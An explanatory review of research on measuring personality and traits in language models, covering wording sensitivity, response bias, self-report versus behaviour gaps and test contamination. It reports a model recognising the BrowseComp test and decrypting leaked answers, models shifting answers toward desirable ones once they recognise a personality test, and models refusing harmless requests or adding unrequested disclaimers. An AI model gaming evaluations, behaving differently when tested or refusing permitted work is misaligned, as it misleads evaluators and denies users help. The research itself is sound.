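F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities that the model answers k or lower under the two prompts. If a new wording changed the probabilities of the worry item's four answers from 0.15, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20, the distance would be 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.55, or about half a step on the scale.

On a Big Five questionnaire, answers to equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the item did. For a substantial share of items, the choice among equivalent prompts explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did, although only the persona was meant to affect them. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities at the answer position may not match the answer a model would write. None of their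 models had more than 14 billion weights or used its reasoning mode.

Models are still sensitive to wording in 2026, but the most detailed measurements come from small open models. Shao and colleagues tested newer models with alternative prompts and found that the profiles depended on context. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a researcher who uses one of those models will have to measure its sensitivity.

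### How good would it feel to win £10?

A researcher can also keep the wording of a question the same and change what else is in the context window. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In some runs, the models rated each amount in a separate prompt. In others, they rated the amounts one after another with their earlier ratings in view, or rated all of them in a single list.

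They summarised the ratings with a curve. For a gain of x pounds the rating is

v(x) = βx^ρ

where β is the rating of a £1 gain and ρ describes the shape. Losses have the same form with a minus sign and their own β and ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If ρ is 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by only 15%. Two models went through all three procedures, with these exponents:

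| | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Kimi K2.5's fitted ratings are about 18 for a £1 win and 29 for a £10 win when the amounts appear in separate prompts, but about 5 and 42 when they appear in a joint list. Researchers who used only separate prompts would conclude that the model is nearly insensitive to amounts, while those who used only the joint list would conclude that it values money almost linearly.

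Even the direction of an effect changed between the two procedures. In separate prompts, Kimi K2.5 rated a £1 gain 3.1 points more intensely than a £1 loss (95% interval 2.8 to 3.4). In the joint list, it rated the loss 1.4 points more intensely (0.7 to 2.3). Both intervals exclude zero, so more runs of either procedure would only have made the researcher more confident in its result. Marks and Vollberg state that their intervals support conclusions about one configuration under their prompts.

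In a second study, about share prices, the exponents rose in the same order, from 0.26–0.43 in separate prompts to 0.52–0.68 and then 0.98–0.99. The joint list also changes the response format, which could encourage a model to spread out its ratings even if it doesn't compare the amounts. Keeping earlier ratings in view partly tests this, because that procedure kept the one-at-a-time format and still straightened the curve. It also made the runs less alike, with some close to a straight line and others close to a step. This may be because runs that begin with slightly different ratings build on them in different ways.

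Some of this variation arises because the questions differ, not because the model is unreliable. People's judgements also shift when they can compare options side by side, because "how good is £10?" and "how good is £10 next to £1 and £12?" are different questions. The model may answer each one consistently, but a score for how Kimi K2.5 values money is then meaningful only for a specified procedure. Likewise, a score on a 40-item inventory depends on whether the researcher uses separate prompts or one long conversation.

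### What unreliability does to correlations

Random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. Under the classical assumptions of test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

The criterion is whatever the test should predict, such as behaviour in a realistic task. Because the true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed correlation between a test with a reliability of 0.40 and a perfectly reliable criterion can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.70, the maximum falls to √(0.40 × 0.70), or about 0.53. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.3 between a questionnaire and behaviour needs to know both reliabilities to tell whether the two are weakly related or poorly measured.

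Which reliability to use depends on what the claim covers. Repeating the test at temperature 0 gives a reliability of 1, which sets no useful ceiling. If the claim is about a trait that should appear under any reasonable wording, the calculation should use the reliability across wordings. Calculating a correlation also requires several units, such as different models or, for a single model, different situations.

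The ceiling assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the questionnaire and the criterion both use lettered options, and some models favour "A" more than others, the shared bias can raise the observed correlation. High reliability doesn't rule this out, since a bias can be perfectly stable. Jung and colleagues also tested whether a stable score measures the right thing, which is a separate question.

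### Building and reporting a set of wordings

Before writing any variants, the researcher should list what must stay constant (the claim in the item, its strength and the meaning of each answer) and what may vary. Kamal and colleagues' categories are a good checklist of what may vary: phrasing, synonyms, spelling, option labels, layout and option order. Schwager and colleagues took most of their variants from published studies, which keeps the set close to what other researchers might use.

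It is hard to reword an item without changing its meaning. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase each item, and then two people reviewed the results separately and agreed on a final version. Even so, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", which is a weaker claim, and an item about "many women" became one about "some women". A model that answers these pairs differently may be reading them correctly. Ideally, people should answer both versions, as Jung and colleagues' participants did. An easier check is to show readers the pairs and ask whether someone could reasonably agree with one version and reject the other.

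The researcher then fixes the set before looking at any scores, so that nobody can keep only the wordings that give convenient scores. Running every combination may be feasible with an open model. Otherwise, a random sample of 40 combinations, balanced for option order, is a reasonable start. Each combination needs several runs, because the variation between runs of the same wording is the baseline for judging the variation between wordings.

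Suppose 40 wordings with ten runs each give an average worry score of 2.6 on a five-point scale (invented figures). The report should also give the range of the averages for single wordings (1.7 to 3.6), their standard deviation (0.5), the standard deviation between runs of the same wording (0.8), the number of averages below the scale's midpoint of 3 (34 of 40), and the number of missing answers. Some of the spread between wordings is noise from having only ten runs of each. Subtracting that noise gives √(0.5² − 0.8²/10), or about 0.43, the spread expected with unlimited runs. The standard error of the overall average can't replace this figure, because it shrinks as wordings are added even if their averages vary just as much.

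Disagreement between versions of an item is sometimes more informative than the average. If a model always picks the second option, balancing the order will produce an average near the middle of the scale. This looks like a moderate opinion, but it reflects a position bias and no measurable opinion on that item. If answers change only in close dilemmas and stay stable in clear choices, this suggests the model is nearly indifferent in the close ones, and the researcher can report which preferences stay the same after rewording. Wordings that differ in meaning, such as those using "many" and those using "some", measure different things and need separate scores.

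These patterns are easy to find after the fact in any large set of prompts. A researcher can test one by writing new wordings of each type, predicting which way the answers will shift, and then running the new prompts.

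## Does a stable score measure the trait it is named after?

A model that always picks the second option gets the same score on every repetition, but that score doesn't measure the trait the test is named after. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at its highest mark. To interpret a score, psychologists usually check whether the items in a scale correlate with each other, whether they form the groups that theory predicts, and whether the score is related to other tests and to behaviour. These checks mostly rely on differences between respondents, and a single model is only one respondent.

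### Internal consistency with one respondent

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of a scale give matching results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose answers have an average correlation of r̄ with each other, after recoding the reverse-keyed ones, its standardised form is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81 (3 / 3.7). In a sample of people, this means that those who agree more strongly than average with one item about worry also tend to agree more strongly with the rest.

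With one model, the meaning of alpha depends on where the variation comes from. At temperature 0 with one prompt, there is no variation and alpha is undefined. At temperature 1, with each item in its own context window, the answers vary, but the answers to items 1 and 2 in run 17 are linked only because the researcher put them in the same spreadsheet row. The expected correlation between items is zero, so alpha is close to zero even if the model has a perfectly coherent tendency and strongly agrees with all ten worry items nearly every time.

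When a researcher pairs answers by wording instead, items can correlate because one wording raises all the answers and another lowers them. A high alpha then indicates sensitivity to wording, which is a defect.

Answers also correlate when the whole inventory is given in one conversation, because later answers depend on earlier ones. Lin regards that consistency as a property of the conversation, not evidence of a trait. Li, Lin (a different Lin) and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *AI Psychometrics*. They found that changing the temperature or the random seed gave too little variation for their statistics, so they started each run with a randomly chosen question and a random answer to it. The model then answered the remaining questions one by one, with all the earlier answers still in the conversation. The questions asked how useful and easy to understand Amazon's product recommendations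 were, and whether the respondent would shop there again.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 met all the criteria for validity, and Llama 2 missed one. Li and colleagues treat this as a test of psychological reasoning, and it is informative for that purpose because it shows that the models could fill in a questionnaire consistently with the first answer. It doesn't measure any model's attitude to Amazon, since the differences between runs began with a random number.

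Jung and colleagues left alpha and factor analysis out of their study of sexism, racism and morality tests because it was unclear what a proper sample of language models would be.

### Structure across people, structure within one

Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that could account for the correlations among many test items. The Big Five came out of analyses of this kind. Borsboom (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, explains that such correlations describe differences between people, and don't show that each person has five corresponding dimensions inside them. Heritability has the same limitation. If genes account for 80% of the differences in height between people, they do not account for 160 of one person's 200 centimetres. If only one person were alive, that person's height would have no heritability, because there would be no differences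 to explain.

Two variables can even be related in opposite directions across people and within one person. In Borsboom's hypothetical example, coffee makes every drinker more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic. Real data show milder versions of this. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research by Fisher and colleagues in which more fearful people were also more avoidant, but a few individuals became less avoidant as their own fear rose. It also cites Molenaar and Campbell's factor analysis of Big Five questionnaires that single individuals answered repeatedly, as evidence that the factor structure of one person's answers over time need not match the structure across people.

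Finding five factors across fifty models would therefore not show that any one model has five dispositions, and a particular model could still be consistently cautious even if the analysis did not find those factors.

Lin draws on a definition of validity that does not refer to a population. A test measures an attribute if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. This definition suits research on one model better, but it is demanding because the researcher has to change the attribute and not just the prompt. Work on planted traits attempts this. Theorists dispute whether ordinary psychometric models support such a claim about an individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) describes an earlier argument that these models support causal claims only about differences between people, and a reply by Weinberger that a latent trait which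 causes anything must do so within a person.

### Persona prompts as artificial respondents

Researchers can get a sample from a single model by giving it a different character in each run. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues did this with 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They combined each of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which made 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items in separate prompts, and the researchers took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

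The items came from two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, and from 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. Using two questionnaires makes it possible to check convergent validity (two tests of the same trait should correlate) and discriminant validity (tests of different traits should correlate less). For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, which exceeded the correlations between different traits by an average of 0.48. Google's older Flan-PaLM 540B did about equally well. Models without post-training on instructions failed these checks. In Llama 2 70B, the average correlation for the same trait was 0.00, compared with 0.82 in its chat version.

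Scores also correlated with the other tests much as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for instance, simulated respondents who scored higher on conscientiousness put more value on achievement (a correlation of 0.74). Serapio-García and colleagues then used trait adjectives to describe characters at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and the scores closely followed the requested level in eleven of the twelve models tested.

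This is strong evidence that some models can play a consistent character. But the respondents are the 1,250 prompts, so the correlations describe differences between prompts. Suppose a model gives extraverted answers for a character who loves hosting dinners, introverted answers for one who avoids parties, and answers at the midpoint when the prompt describes no one. Alpha across the characters could be 0.95, but that would not be evidence of the model's own extraversion. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly reflect this in their conclusions, which refer to personality that models "synthesize" under particular prompts.

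The choice of characters also affects the statistics. A set with more extreme characters has more variance, which usually raises correlations. Jung and colleagues object that the results could depend on which personas a researcher picks. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* also used prompts that steered models towards particular personality types, and the variation did not separate into five factors as it does in people.

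### Fifty-six models and a tendency to pick one end

Another way to get a sample is to compare many models, each answering without an assigned character. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 29 instruments to 56 models (46 open and 10 proprietary). Five of the instruments were the Big Five scales of the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Each model answered each item in a separate context window at temperature 0.

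Meyer and colleagues wanted to separate a trait from response bias, which is a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one answer label whatever the item says. Their equation for respondent i's answer to item j is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is the bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates a high level of the trait ("I worry about things"), and −1 for a reverse-keyed one ("I keep my cool"). An anxious respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent with a bias towards high numbers will tend to agree with both. Apart from noise, the average raw answers to the two kinds of item are therefore

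forward mean = θᵢ + bᵢ
reverse mean = 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ

The trait has opposite signs in the two lines and the bias has the same sign. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same questionnaire:

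| Correlation of forward and reverse means | 56 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Under their equation, if there are enough items to make noise negligible, a correlation of ρ means that bias makes up (1 + ρ) / 2 of the stable variation between respondents. For neuroticism, that share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across all five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

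Five models each gave the same number to every item, but the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74 without them. The result also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items with awkward negations, so those negations don't explain it. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a general habit of agreeing with the user can't be the whole cause. Meyer and colleagues don't identify the cause.

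### Why alpha can be high for the wrong reason

A shared bias can make items correlate just as a shared trait can. If bias alone gives every pair of raw answers on a ten-item scale a correlation of 0.6, and all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is 6 / 6.4, or 0.94, which a psychologist would call excellent. If the respondents have the same bias but five of the items are reverse-keyed, recoding those five changes the sign of the correlation for the 25 pairs with opposite keys and leaves the other 20 pairs unchanged. The average correlation becomes −0.07 and alpha falls to −1.67.

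Real instruments behaved much like this. Across the 29 instruments, those with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items, and this relationship was stronger when models answered (r = −0.95) than when people did (r = −0.41). In models, scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the items hardly correlated, and for one task alpha was −0.52. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in all ten combinations of prompting and scoring they tried.

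The lottery tasks did no better than the questionnaires. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that favours the label "B" will appear risk-seeking.

Serapio-García and colleagues found good validity on a questionnaire on which Meyer and colleagues found mostly bias. The two results are compatible because the first study tested models playing characters and the second tested models answering as themselves. The characters' descriptions imply different traits, so their scores can reflect those differences. Models answering as themselves mostly had estimated traits near the midpoint of the scale, so trait differences contributed little to the variation in their scores. Meyer and colleagues think the coefficients reported by Serapio-García and colleagues need re-examination, but bias is unlikely to account for most of them. The 300-item questionnaire has nearly balanced keys, and a bias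 that moved all scores together would not have left scores on different traits distinct.

Borsboom's warning also applies to the 81–90% figure, which is a share of the differences between models and so can mislead about any one model. If developers trained every model to be equally agreeable, trait variance would be zero and bias would explain 100% of the stable differences, even if each model's answers depended almost entirely on the content of the items. The clustering near the midpoint makes this an unlikely explanation of Meyer and colleagues' data as a whole, though it could fit individual models.

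Most of the models they tested were also small open ones, with a median size of 7.5 billion weights. Among the open models, larger ones had only slightly less bias. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, averaged about half as much bias as the open ones (0.23 against 0.48, compared with 0.09 for the average person). A current leading model will therefore probably have less bias than the headline result, but researchers who test one should still measure it.

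### The same check on one model

The two lines for the forward and reverse means contain two unknowns, so a researcher can solve them for a single respondent:

θ̂ = m + ½ (forward mean − reverse mean)
b̂ = ½ (forward mean + reverse mean) − m

If a model's answers on a five-point extraversion scale average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones before recoding, the model agrees with "I am quiet" nearly as much as with "I am outgoing". The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages, or 3 + ½ × 0.4 = 3.2. The bias toward agreeing is half their sum minus the midpoint, or ½ × 8.0 − 3 = 1.0. Unlike alpha, this check needs no other models or personas.

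The example also shows that the choice of items can determine whether a model scores as extraverted or introverted. This model would score 4.2 (clearly extraverted) on a questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items, 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 (clearly introverted) on one with only the reverse-keyed items, and 3.8 on one with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed items.

Repeating the test won't show whether 3.2 differs from 3, because the relevant sample size is the number of items. Suppose there are 30 items of each kind, and the model's answers to items of the same kind have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of both estimates is then ½ × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.13. The bias of 1.0 is more than seven standard errors from zero, while the trait estimate is within two standard errors of the midpoint.

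A model that answers 4 to everything also gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, so a midpoint score here isn't evidence of an average level of the trait, as with position bias.

One weakness of the estimator is that it assumes forward and reverse items are true opposites of equal strength. Someone who worries about things but still keeps their cool could truthfully agree with both items and appear biased. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the equation leaves out such differences between items. If people answering the same items have an average bias near zero and the model's is 1.0, the items are probably not the cause of the model's bias.

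Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale on half of the items, an easier design that nobody had tested. Reversing it on all of the items didn't remove the pattern in their data.

### Does the score predict behaviour?

Balanced keys remove one false explanation of a score, but they don't establish that what remains of the score is related to how the model behaves when it isn't asked to describe itself.

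Jung and colleagues checked both kinds of evidence. Scores on their tests correlated in the expected directions. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). They then gave the models ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and advising people on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour in these tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity.

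A negative correlation is worse for a user of the test than no correlation, because the test then tends to rank the models with the most biased output as the least biased. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. But one task per trait is weak evidence, and a count of stereotyped words in letters is an imperfect measure of sexism.

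The mismatch might also come from using human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Contreras used no personas and weighted each model equally in the factor analysis, so the variation was between models. The analysis found five factors, which appeared again in the second half of the runs. Their alphas were 0.93 or higher.

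For behaviour, Contreras sent the models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. Human raters judged 300 of them. Three of the tested models served as judges for the whole set, though none rated responses from its own developer's models. The correlations between models' self-descriptions and the human ratings were:

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | 95% interval |
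|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |

The average correlation was 0.09. Noisy ratings don't explain this, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness shows the mismatch most clearly, because people and judge models agreed well on which models were cautious (0.63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but human raters found it slightly more guarded. Verbosity may be an exception, but self-described verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a response (0.12).

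With only 25 models, the intervals for single factors are wide, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The result for the average is firmer, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Twenty prompts are also a small sample of what people ask chatbots.

Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant in a single test (p = 0.04). If it replicates, a questionnaire checked against a language model's ratings could look valid because the judge and the tested model associate similar traits with a helpful assistant.

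*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour in scenarios based on the same traits. A model's behavioural profile also changed with the register, or style of language, of the scenario. Profiles of the same model in different registers correlated at 0.76 on average, and in one case at only 0.37. A questionnaire can't predict behaviour in general if behaviour differs that much between settings.

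When a prompt defines a character, questionnaire scores and behaviour can agree more closely, because the same words shape both. Lin describes a study in which personas' questionnaire scores matched their assigned profiles and were related, to varying degrees, to how human readers judged the personality in their stories. This doesn't always happen. In simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority tells participants to give a stranger electric shocks, models prompted to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no personality prompt, although agreeable characters might be expected to comply.

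### Tests built for models

Several research groups have concluded that the questionnaires are the problem and have built other instruments. Lin describes three that produced more coherent results.

Ye and colleagues infer a model's values from text it writes freely instead of asking it to rate statements. Schwartz's theory arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values such as kindness and fairness close together and conflicting ones such as kindness and power far apart. Ratings by language models tend to violate this arrangement, but the values inferred from free text largely reproduced it.

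The second is TRAIT, described in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). It turns questionnaire items into everyday situations with a choice of actions. On this test, agreeableness correlated strongly and negatively with the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy), as theory predicts.

Ma and colleagues moved further away from self-report with the Core Sentiment Inventory. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how readily people pair words, to measure whether a model links 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative sentiment. The scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote.

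These results suggest that poor results from ordinary questionnaires don't rule out stable dispositions. What the three studies show depends on whether the variation came from personas, from different models or from different texts by one model, which Lin doesn't report. If it came from personas, a negative correlation between agreeableness and the Dark Triad shows that a model portrays nice and nasty characters consistently. If it came from different models, the correlation describes how models differ. Neither would show that the two tendencies are linked within one model. The 0.85 is impressive as a prediction, but the test and the criterion both measure positive and negative language, so it supports a claim about a model's tone more than one about optimism.

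Items that describe a situation and offer a choice of actions also need balanced labels, and they may not measure the same thing as ratings. Contreras wrote both kinds of item for the same tendencies, and the models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07).

The most thoroughly tested of the new questionnaires, the 48-item Pinocchio Inventory, measures something narrower than personality. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 50 models to 45 human questionnaires and found two dimensions on which the models differed, both of which the inventory measures. The first is a model's willingness to attribute distress, loss of control and flaws to itself. The second is its tendency to describe itself as warm, absorbed and finding meaning.

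They developed it with 41 of the original models. They again compared models answering as themselves and, in a separate condition, had them answer as a typical person. Alphas were between 0.82 and 0.94. Three forms of the test that shared no sentences correlated at 0.84 for the same dimension and at 0.27 for different ones, and scores eight months later correlated at 0.93 with the earlier ones. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so response bias could have inflated the alphas. It can't have dominated the scores, though, because a bias towards agreement would have raised both scales and made them correlate far more strongly than 0.27.

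Plisiecki and colleagues also have the kind of causal evidence that Lin asks for. In 67 cases they could test the same model before and after post-training, and the warm self-description increased in 62 of them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Post-training therefore changed something in the model that affects the score, though this may be only how the model talks about itself. They present their theory as one of self-report, and asking a model to describe itself is a sensible way to measure that. Using the score to predict whether the model will treat users warmly would require further evidence.

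*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for traits in behaviour, by pooling many records of each model at work and finding what distinguishes one model from another. It observes that studies of the gap between self-report and behaviour have each measured it in a new setting designed for that study. The sizes of the gaps are therefore hard to compare.

### Testing a prediction within one model

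Contreras and Jung and colleagues compared models, so their correlations don't show whether a particular model describes itself accurately. A researcher can test that by using situations in place of respondents. For example, the researcher could choose 40 kinds of request, from medical questions to recipes, and ask the model in separate runs how likely it would be to add a disclaimer to its reply to each kind. The researcher would then send 20 differently worded requests of each kind and count the disclaimers. The correlation between the 40 predictions and the 40 observed rates measures validity for this one model.

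The rates a model predicts for its own behavior need a separate check. Suppose the model predicts that it will add disclaimers to 60% of medical replies and 10% of recipes, but it adds them to 95% and 45% (invented figures). It correctly predicts more disclaimers in medical replies, but underestimates both rates by 35 percentage points. A correlation would miss that underestimate, which matters to a user who wants to know how often the model hedges.

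## What if the model knows the test or notices that it is being tested?

Comparing a model's predictions about itself with its behavior in a test is useful only if the model would behave the same way when nobody was testing it. It also helps if the model wasn't trained on descriptions of the test. Professional standards for testing people require examiners to keep test material from future examinees. Löhn and colleagues apply the same rule to language models and say that their training data shouldn't contain the test. But the training data almost certainly contains published inventories and famous experiments.

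A model may reproduce an answer that its training text associates with the item, which is called contamination. It may also infer from the prompt that someone is evaluating it and adjust its answer. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model could give the textbook answer to a famous puzzle buried in a customer's email without treating the email as a test, or it could recognise a puzzle written this morning as a test even though no existing text contains the answer.

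### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Contamination can affect a model's score on a personality test even though the items have no correct answers to leak. Lin gives the example of Big Five items that appear word for word in text collected from the web, so a model's answers may reflect memorised associations instead of a trait. Developers of the most popular models rarely let outsiders search their training data, so researchers usually can't check whether it contains the items. The effect is easier to see in tasks that have correct answers.

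Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave GPT models stories adapted from tests for children. In one, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label. The model has to predict what Sam believes is inside. A GPT-3.5 model correctly predicted chocolate and solved about nine in ten such tasks.

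Ullman (2023) replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe it held chocolate. It made the same mistake when it was Sam who had filled the bag. Each change reverses the correct answer but leaves most of the story the same, so a model that has only learned how such stories usually end will answer incorrectly.

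Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. I agree if the claim is that the model can keep track of what people believe, because that ability should extend to stories with transparent bags. The failures matter less if the claim is about how often the model gets ordinary stories right. Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), included such checks in the scoring. Each task combined a story about a false belief with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. Much of GPT-3.5's earlier success probably came from stories in which the usual answer happened to be correct.

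*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) describes a high score that may have come from a fixed bias rather than skill. In the paper's faux pas test, a character accidentally says something hurtful, such as insulting curtains without knowing that the listener has just bought them. The last question is whether the speaker knew, and the correct answer is always no. Llama 2 70B did better than people on this test, while GPT-4 did worse, often because it replied that the story didn't give enough information. The researchers then asked which was more likely, and rewrote some of the stories so that the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 did well on this version. Llama 2 kept answering that the speaker didn't know, so its original high score may have reflected only that habit.

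These results describe models from 2022 and 2023, and they aren't evidence that current models fail in the same way. If a 2026 model passed the transparent bag task, that would be weak evidence of theory of mind, because Ullman's alterations have also been public for more than three years.

A model with a search tool can also find test answers that weren't in its training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories that a model could come across while searching. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

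### Being a good subject

Psychologists have long had to deal with participants who try to work out an experiment's purpose. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne described giving people 2,000 sheets of random numbers to add up, expecting them to refuse soon. They carried on for hours, even when told to tear up each sheet after finishing it. Orne concluded that participants want to be good subjects and look for hints about what the researcher hopes to find. He called these hints demand characteristics. A related problem in questionnaires is social desirability bias, the tendency to shift answers towards what other people approve of.

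Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested models for this bias by varying how much of a questionnaire they could see. They gave models a 100-item Big Five inventory in batches, each in a fresh context window, with 30 trials per model. With one item per prompt, the model had little to show that it was taking a personality test. With 20, it was fairly obvious. GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale were:

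| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the direction people prefer, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures the spread among people, so low sampling noise can't inflate the shift as it inflates Cohen's d. To compare models, Salecha and colleagues used 1 and 10 items per prompt. The shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

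A batch of 20 items also makes the prompt longer and lets the model compare items, and either change could move the scores even if the model doesn't recognise the test. Two further results make recognition a more plausible explanation. When Salecha and colleagues showed models five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single item belonged to a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. The second result is better evidence because the number of items stayed at one. However, recognition and bias are only loosely linked. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by only 0.29, less than PaLM 2 (0.36), even though PaLM 2 recognised the survey only 55% of the time.

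A general tendency to choose high numbers explains part of the effect. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed and 0.37 when every item was reverse-keyed. If the two versions are otherwise equivalent, averaging them cancels that tendency and leaves about 0.57 points. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which suggests that memory of the exact wording wasn't the cause, but the model could still recognize the paraphrased items as a personality test.

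*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* used a similar design on four somewhat newer models, with 100 trials per condition. When all the questions appeared together, the answers moved in the desirable direction in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mini's depression score changed the most, falling from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

These data suggest that the answers to isolated questions are more distorted than the others. The prompt told the models to answer as a random member of the public, and the average score in a large general-population survey was about 3. The score of 17.5 from isolated questions is much further from that average than the other score, 5.6. The paper suggests that a model without context may tend to choose an answer near the middle of the scale, although the scores for drinking don't fit that explanation. GPT-4's isolated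 answers in the table are also mostly close to the midpoint of 3. Both studies show that the scores depend on how much of the test the model can see, but neither establishes which score is closer to a trait of the model.

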